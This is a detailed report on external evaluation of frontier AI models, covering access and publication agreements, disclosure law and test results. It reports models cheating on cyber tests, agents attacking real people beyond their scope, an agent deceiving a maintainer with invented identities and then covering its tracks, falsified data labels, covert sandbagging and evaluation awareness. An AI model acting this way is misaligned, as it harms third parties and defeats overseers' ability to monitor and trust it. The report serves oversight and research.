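# Mandatory disclosure of dangerous AI behaviour found by outside evaluators

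## What external evaluations are and who sees the results

An external evaluation is a test of an AI model by someone other than the company that built it. Most of these tests are of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at the time. The companies that train these models and decide when to release them, called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outside testers check whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network, and whether it does things nobody asked for, such as deceiving the person it works for.

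When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its tests, risks and safeguards, and they decide what the card includes. An evaluator with privileged access can publish only what its agreement with the developer allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these agreements as bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work. Several sets of terms became public in the autumn of 2026, and they differ considerably.

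### The route of a finding

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that argument using some non-public material. Part of this material came from an earlier review. According to METR, Anthropic had supplied five passages missing from a published report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions for that earlier review. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later updated the review and published both versions, with an appendix on how they differed.

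For an outside reader this is close to the best case. People who had seen confidential evidence reached an unwelcome judgement and printed it.

Results from testing a model itself often reach the public through the developer's system card as well. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and gave the company an interim report by 1 August. OpenAI then described the evaluation in a section of the system card, and METR published its own report. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the material removed before publication included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought this kind of pre-publication review was reasonable for a public document not intended as formal oversight.

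METR followed a similar procedure on a larger scale in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Each company got a private report first and could then approve the use of non-public evidence, according to a thread reposted as Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. In the public version, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR says at the start that no further redacted information mattered to the conclusions, except where noted.

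By November METR could no longer offer that assurance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason may well be fair, but readers cannot inspect the main support for METR's conclusions, and they know this only because the agreement let METR tell them.

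Other findings go only to the developer. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American government institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release, which outsiders can easily miss. A government institute may also keep a result inside government. Sometimes an evaluator has no right to share its findings outside the company, as when METR ran its early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements.

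### What the testers are looking for

A capability is something a model can do when a person asks or pushes it to. If a tester tells a model to take over a simulated company network and the model succeeds, the tester has found a capability. A propensity is something a model tends to do unasked. For example, a model working on an ordinary coding task might find a password and use it to reach a server outside its permissions. A disclosure rule that covers only dangerous capabilities would miss this case, because the skill involved may be trivial and the concern is that the model acted unasked.

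Testers also distinguish behaviour they have elicited from behaviour that occurs in normal use. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, plans to investigate whether strong tests can elicit attempts by OpenAI's models to subvert the controls on them. It will separately investigate whether such attempts occur when OpenAI uses the models internally. An elicited attempt shows that the model misbehaves in some situation, perhaps a contrived one, while an attempt during everyday work shows that such a situation has already arisen.

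A model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo reports that its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated this effect. An evaluation that finds no dangerous behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, at least about the model's propensities.

An audit differs from an evaluation, although press coverage often confuses the two. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. An evaluator might measure how often a model lies to its user, while an auditor would check whether the developer ran every test it had promised and whether the results match the system card. METR's review of the February risk report was closer to an audit than to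 an evaluation.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field is not ready for the word "audit", because companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. If she is right, an evaluator's verdict alone is worth less than a financial auditor's signature, because no agreed procedure supports it. The underlying evidence then matters more, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November report.

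### Who does the testing

The main government evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both work with developers through voluntary agreements, such as those described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). According to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by May 2026. She notes that CAISI concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and she does not consider it independent of industry. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, argued in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside organisations lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace these reviews.

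Developers also invite non-profits and private firms to evaluate their models, among them METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. These evaluators can see a good deal. For a review in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. Taking money from developers could threaten evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no payment for risk assessments, although companies have given it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models). It has other funders, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Developers have more influence through their control of access, since an evaluator that loses access cannot do this kind of work.

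The remaining group is researchers who test released models without the developer's invitation, as METR occasionally does. These researchers can publish without a developer's approval, but they start after release and see only the public product, with its safeguards in place. Brundage and colleagues point out that some dangerous systems may never leave the company, and that public information seldom shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

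Practical conditions decide much of what a test can find:

- **Safeguards.** With the safeguards switched off, testers learn what someone who got past them could obtain. With them on, testers learn what an ordinary user could obtain. A result is hard to interpret without knowing which condition applied.
- **Time.** After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators at first had two days on site, and six in the end. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the volume of material forced them to delegate heavily to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.
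- **Confidentiality, in both directions.** An evaluator may want to keep its test questions from the developer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one developer offered not to retain evaluators' data on request, but added that this was not always feasible before release.

### What the published terms allow

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators deeper access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge of "employee-like access". Reuters' October article *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites the agency's report from earlier that week that during negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets.

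Anthropic has settled on three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, adds access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders see the material and report reasoned conclusions.

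OpenAI's terms followed on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR's first assignment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind.

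The table compares four of the arrangements. The Anthropic terms come from Reuters's reporting. The OpenAI terms come from the assessors, Mother Jones, and the commentator thezvi, whose *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the documents at length.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware and office space; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto over findings on risk; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public |
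| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models and training records; OpenAI chooses the staff they can speak with | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

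Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may decline to attest, but Apollo can then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would learn that a gap exists and roughly where, but not what the employee said.

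Critics doubt that this honours Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak with staff who are not on the approved list. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden, thezvi reports. They know the company from the inside, but they are hardly neutral. The written terms alone show that assessors have less access than employees.

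### What, to whom and when

People who call for "disclosure" of test results can mean different things. They may disagree about whether a developer must disclose the conclusion alone, the evidence behind it, or only the fact that something is missing. They may also disagree about who should receive the results, since a confidential report to a government office and a public document serve different purposes. And they may disagree about timing. OpenAI had METR's interim findings on GPT-5 before the public did, and a rule that requires publication when the model is released doesn't address a danger that arises inside the company months earlier.

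An American rule on cyber incidents shows how a law can specify who must disclose what, to whom and by when. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to publicly disclose the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

US law has no broad requirement that developers publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour, alarming new capabilities or deceptive conduct that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA carried on 16 September 2026. All 50 states do require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. California has also begun to regulate the largest developers directly. But a developer that sees something alarming in a test may have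 no clear obligation to publish it if the finding involves no breach, does not affect investors or harm consumers, and triggers no sector-specific rule.

The position had not changed by the start of December. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up only a voluntary route, through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order expressly rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance. In late November the lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, still listed incident reporting and independent audits among the proposals Congress had not passed. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a proposal asking lawmakers to require testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic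 προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

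## Dangerous behaviour reported by outside evaluators

In 2026 outside evaluators reported on AI models that could take over a simulated company network, that cheated in tests, and that tried to deceive real people nobody had told them to contact. AISI, the British government's evaluator, published many of its findings itself. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, included results from Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on details such as the number of runs, the safeguards in place and whether the model could tell it was being tested.

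### Attacking computer networks

Since 2023, AISI has tested how well AI models can hack. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Its harder tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many steps across several machines.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The main test was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI ran the model ten times, allowing up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The model completed the whole attack three times, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps per attempt,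 compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. On expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is only weak evidence of how skilled it is at industrial attacks.

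By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI pointed out that capability can jump without a new model release. A law that required reports only at release could miss such a jump.

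Both ranges were easier than many real targets. The model began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The token limit, however, may have made the test understate the danger. Performance was still improving as attempts reached the limit, and AISI expects the model would have done better with a higher one.

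AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. There is little evidence for the longest tasks, because only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Once a model passes every task, the test cannot measure how much further its ability goes.

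### Reading a result from ten attempts

Ten attempts are very few, and the percentage they give can mislead. Let *p* be the model's true success rate on The Last Ones, meaning the share it would complete over thousands of attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally difficult, the chance of exactly *k* successes in ten is

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten attempts succeed. Three successes make 30% the best single estimate of *p*, but quite different values could have produced the same result.

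A statistician can find the plausible values of *p* by asking how low or high it could be before the result became very surprising. If the true rate were 6.7%, the chance of three or more successes in ten would be about 2.5%. If it were 65%, the chance of three or fewer would also be about 2.5%. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 7% to 65%.

The same calculation for the newer version's six successes gives an interval from 26% to 88%, which overlaps widely with the first. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes in their twenty combined attempts about 18% of the time by chance. These counts therefore don't establish that the newer version was better at The Last Ones, although its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

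However, three successes are enough to prove that the capability exists, and an attacker may not need a high success rate. Even if the true rate were 7%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, early failures might alert a defender, a possibility the range did not simulate.

More runs cost more money and take more time. AISI has since released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

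### Hacking real software

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware, in an environment without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Some of the successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, which Irregular is disclosing to the people who can fix them. In a separate set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. Astra's average success rate on these scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

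Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category. These results do not establish the limit of what the models can do, because an evaluator can fail to draw out a capability that a model has. OpenAI's own experts found that Astra could develop working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system in a laboratory, and OpenAI placed the model at Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

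Sceptics doubt that such scores translate into danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes one of their arguments, which is that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast, but a weaker argument that the capability is harmless. Evaluators often switch off safeguards that stay on for ordinary users, and if those safeguards work, one would expect GPT-5.5's launch to be quiet even if the capability is dangerous.

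Those safeguards offer much less protection once anyone can download a model and modify it. AISI compared closed models with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. The open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, down from the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also jointly tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3. According to AISI's summary, their preliminary finding is that Kimi K3 trails the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

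If the gap between closed and downloadable models stays the same, a test of a closed model gives several months' warning of what anyone will be able to download, but defenders benefit only if someone tells them the results.

### Biology and chemistry

Evaluators use safer substitutes to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The simplest is a set of difficult questions. In its first two years, up to the end of 2025, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems and compared their answers with those of people who had doctorates or equivalent professional experience. The experts' baseline was 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology questions. AISI reported that frontier models had far surpassed this baseline in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry. It also said that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful as an experienced researcher in a laboratory,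 so it tests whether models can write protocols and troubleshoot failed experiments too.

SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's production filters off. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, the highest result SecureBio had seen. The 36 experts who were given SecureBio's virology questions averaged 22.1%. The comparison is not exact, because SecureBio left out the questions that Astra refused to answer.

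Other biology scores stayed level or fell. On a test about human pathogens, Astra scored 65.9%, against 66.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on another test the score fell from 67.6% to 61.6%. Astra improved more clearly at practical computer work. SecureBio asked AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a series of actions, to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers. Across six such tasks, a version of Astra that OpenAI had trained not to refuse reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

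SecureBio also tested whether the model could help someone get around biosecurity screening. The overall score rose only from 0.726 to 0.728, but one response was the first to receive full credit on both of SecureBio's criteria. SecureBio's experts then raised doubts about the efficiency and reliability of the plan in that response, so it was unclear whether it would work in practice. OpenAI published both the full-credit response and the doubts, and readers need both to judge the finding.

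None of these results shows that a beginner with an AI model could produce a pathogen. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" risk in biology and chemistry partly as a precaution, and says further studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

Evaluators also test possible remedies, such as removing dangerous material from a model's training data. In October AISI found this effective for open-weight protein models, but the effect might not last if someone trains the model further.

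### Cheating in tests

A high score on any of these tests counts for less if the model cheated. AISI defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal in a way the task should not permit. For example, a model might search the internet for the answer or attack the system that runs the test. AISI uses the word without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

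In July AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in the analysis had attempted to cheat in some cyber tests. Nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates from AISI's chart:

- GPT-5.4: 14.1% of runs (67 of 475)
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
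- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

The order at the top of this list is uncertain. Assuming the 475 runs are independent, GPT-5.4's true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 18%, a range that includes the measured rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

AISI identified these attempts with a second AI model that read through each run and flagged suspicious actions. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms, but the monitor may still have missed cases, so the rates are lower bounds. When asked directly, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, often contained nothing about the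 cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

An error made one test impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually used an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Cheating could also distort the results reported earlier in this section. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published figures. This review takes time and does not always make a test's results reliable. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider who sees only a success rate cannot tell whether anyone checked how the model achieved it.

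### Acting without permission

A week after AISI published its work on cheating, it discovered that some of its test agents had acted against real people. The agents were working on two cyber ranges. AISI had given them access to the live internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity). It wanted to measure the most the models could do.

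AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, took 17 of these actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs, took the other two in a single run. AISI recorded none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, planted instructions meant to manipulate other AI systems, and left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, but says that several attempts failed only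 because people were vigilant.

A second outside tester disclosed similar cases on the same day, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Both disclosures followed other incidents in which models had broken into real companies' systems during testing.

AISI's evidence shows that unsanctioned actions are possible, but it gives little idea of how common they are. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) included at least one. The calculation for The Last Ones assumed independent attempts, but these runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and some later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

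The test conditions explain part of what happened. AISI had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. AISI had also not specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or manipulating people. Yet some agents went beyond the scope even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI had deliberately connected the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agents ran, to the internet, so the agents did not break out of it.

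AISI then simulated the problem and tested GPT-6 Astra on it. Other AI models simulated the outside world's responses, so the agent could not reach any real system. Each scenario was a difficult cyber task in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not specify whether internet use was allowed. When AISI made the limits more explicit, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%).

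A small change in wording therefore cut the rate by a factor of thirty. The 12% rate applies to Astra under one set of instructions and is not a fixed property of the model. The result is only partly reassuring, because in a subset of runs that AISI chose as more likely to produce the behaviour, Astra always considered the scope of the task in its reasoning and still often went beyond it. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated messages.

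On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more frequently than previous OpenAI models.

A model can also exceed its instructions because an outsider inserts new ones into a web page or document it reads. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against such attacks, tried 1,810 of them on Astra with its safeguards on. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

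### Deception and sabotage

The July incident involved deception as well as unauthorised action. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the Mythos 5 agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without a specific instruction to deceive. AISI regards the deception as a by-product of the agent pursuing its task.

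AISI's technical report, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, leaves open how far the model recognised that the targets of its deception were real people. An agent that believes it is playing a part in an exercise differs from one that knowingly manipulates a stranger, even if both send the same messages. AISI published a further analysis on 23 October of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

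Apollo Research looked for deception more systematically, testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for strategic deception and sabotage in six artificial environments. In one environment, Astra had to label data for a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When answering some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a human or held back a correction.

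Apollo then changed the prompt to explain how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs.

The difference between the two models is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. In a related test, AISI placed Astra in a simulated AI company and found no instance of the model sabotaging safety research without being told to. These are real improvements on the measures that Apollo and AISI chose. But Apollo declined to treat the low rates it found as substantial evidence about whether the model was well aligned, meaning whether it would reliably act as its developer intends.

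### Recognising a test

Apollo's reason was evaluation awareness, which it measured by counting how often a model's written reasoning showed that the model thought it was being evaluated. At the second-highest reasoning setting, this happened in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, it happened in 50.6%. Apollo also had three days for testing and could read Astra's reasoning at high volume on only two of them.

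Zero false labels in 20,000 runs would normally imply a true rate below about 1 in 6,700, but that figure applies only to the test environment. If Astra behaved well because it recognised the environment, another 20,000 runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. AISI says its results would be notably weaker evidence about real situations if Astra attacked outside targets only when it correctly reasoned that they were simulated. But AISI also points to earlier security incidents in which other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted, so a model that believes it is in a test may still harm real people.

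One response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue them in a reconstructed workspace. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, far below Apollo's figures, though GPT-5.6 Sol showed it in only 2.8%. On the tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol.

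That comparison helps, but it can rule out only awareness that the model writes down. AISI found that Astra can now do much more without writing anything down. It estimated that Astra, with no written reasoning, has a 50% chance of solving a mathematics problem that takes a person 30.9 minutes. The equivalent for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes, although AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. When AISI asked models to keep their written reasoning within a given constraint, Astra complied in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. AISI concluded that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed.

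Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and took steps to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Even a test that no model could recognise would not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because evaluators deliberately choose hard or tempting situations. When AISI disclosed the July incident, it reported no clear indication that models were behaving in similar ways outside testing. Measuring how often they do would require monitoring ordinary use, and the developer controls most records of that use.

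### The findings in one table

The table gives the number of runs wherever the evaluator or OpenAI published it. All the results for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's system card.

| Behaviour | Evaluator and model | Set-up | Runs | Result | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | AISI; Claude Mythos Preview | 32-step simulated network without defenders | 10 | 3 completed | AISI, April 2026 |
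| Network attack | AISI; newer version of Mythos Preview | The same network, and a second range | 10 on each | 6 completed; 3 completed on the second range | AISI, May 2026 |
| Network attack | AISI; GPT-5.5 | 32-step simulated network without defenders | 10 | 3 completed | AISI, May 2026 |
| Exploiting software flaws | Irregular; GPT-6 Astra | Real software and hardware, no public internet | 226 challenges | 86 solved; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
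| Biological knowledge | SecureBio; GPT-6 Astra | Virology troubleshooting questions, filters off | Not given | 57.8%, excluding refusals | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Cheating | AISI; five models | Cyber tasks, with no prompt to cheat | 475 for GPT-5.4 | 14.1% for GPT-5.4; 7.8% to 12.6% for the others | AISI, July 2026; rates in The Decoder |
| Unauthorised action | AISI; seven models | Cyber ranges with live internet, filters off | 122 | 19 actions in 10 runs | AISI, August 2026 |
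| Unauthorised action | AISI; GPT-6 Astra | Simulated internet, limits not explicit | 499 | 60 attacked out-of-scope targets | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Unauthorised action | AISI; GPT-6 Astra | Simulated internet, limits more explicit | 500 | 2 attacked out-of-scope targets | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Deception | Apollo; GPT-6 Astra | Simulated research task | 10,000 | 17 with false labels; GPT-5.6 Sol had 36 in 100 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
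| Sabotage | AISI; GPT-6 Astra | Safety research in a simulated AI company | Not given | None found | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Evaluation awareness | Apollo; GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning in deception and sabotage tests | Not given | 41.1% or 50.6% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting | OpenAI, September 2026 |

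## What system cards pass on from outside testing

All the outside results on GPT-6 Astra in the table above reached the public through a document OpenAI wrote. This doesn't necessarily distort them, but a developer can report an evaluator's finding with its run counts and caveats, shorten it to a phrase, or leave it out. Readers need a second account to tell which the developer did, and one exists for several recent findings.

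### The outside tests in OpenAI's card

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. It reports outside testers' results under eight headings. OpenAI names five of the testers, but not the four "private red-teaming organizations" that looked for jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The table lists the information in the card about the conditions of each test, with one of the less favourable results.

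| Tester | Version and safeguards | Testing time | Earlier model for comparison | A less favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, on unauthorised attacks | Not specified | Not given | None | Attacks on out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs |
| AISI, on how well an overseer could monitor the model | Not specified | "Limited", no figure | GPT-5.6 Sol on most measures | Up to 80% of reasoning summaries missing in long simulated attacks |
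| Apollo | Near-final version with visible reasoning | Three days | GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 | Signs of test awareness in up to 50.6% of samples |
| SecureBio | Pre-release versions with filters off; two configurations with safeguards | Not given | GPT-5.6 Sol | No refusal for 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought the model should refuse |
| Irregular | Not specified; no public internet | Not given | GPT-5.6 Sol | Working attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases |
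| Gray Swan | Version with safeguards on | Not given; up to 15 attempts per scenario | GPT-5.6 Sol | Estimated attack success of 8.5% |
| Four unnamed firms | Testing interface that showed where safeguards blocked a request | Not given | None | None; no jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria |

Only Apollo's entry gives the length of the test in days. OpenAI reports that AISI had too little time to complete the monitoring tests in which Astra would have worked as an agent. It also reports that Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so Apollo had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

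The card contains plenty of bad news, much of it from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, which means to do badly on a test on purpose, and to avoid detection. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. This is awkward for a developer to publish because it weakens the evidence from every capability test in the card, including those run by outsiders.

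The card's summary leaves out what AISI and Apollo found. It opens the card with seven points about the safety of the launch, which OpenAI also published as a separate page. The fifth point is that Astra has become harder to monitor. The third is that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope", but the summary omits that AISI, a government institute, saw Astra attack targets outside its scope.

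The result from the four unnamed firms is the hardest to assess. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability survived. The firms found none that qualified. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and OpenAI says it added defences against them. It estimates that one part of this internal work took 200,000 hours of computing on a standard chip. It gives no measure of effort for the outside firms, so readers can't tell how thoroughly they searched or how much weight to give their result.

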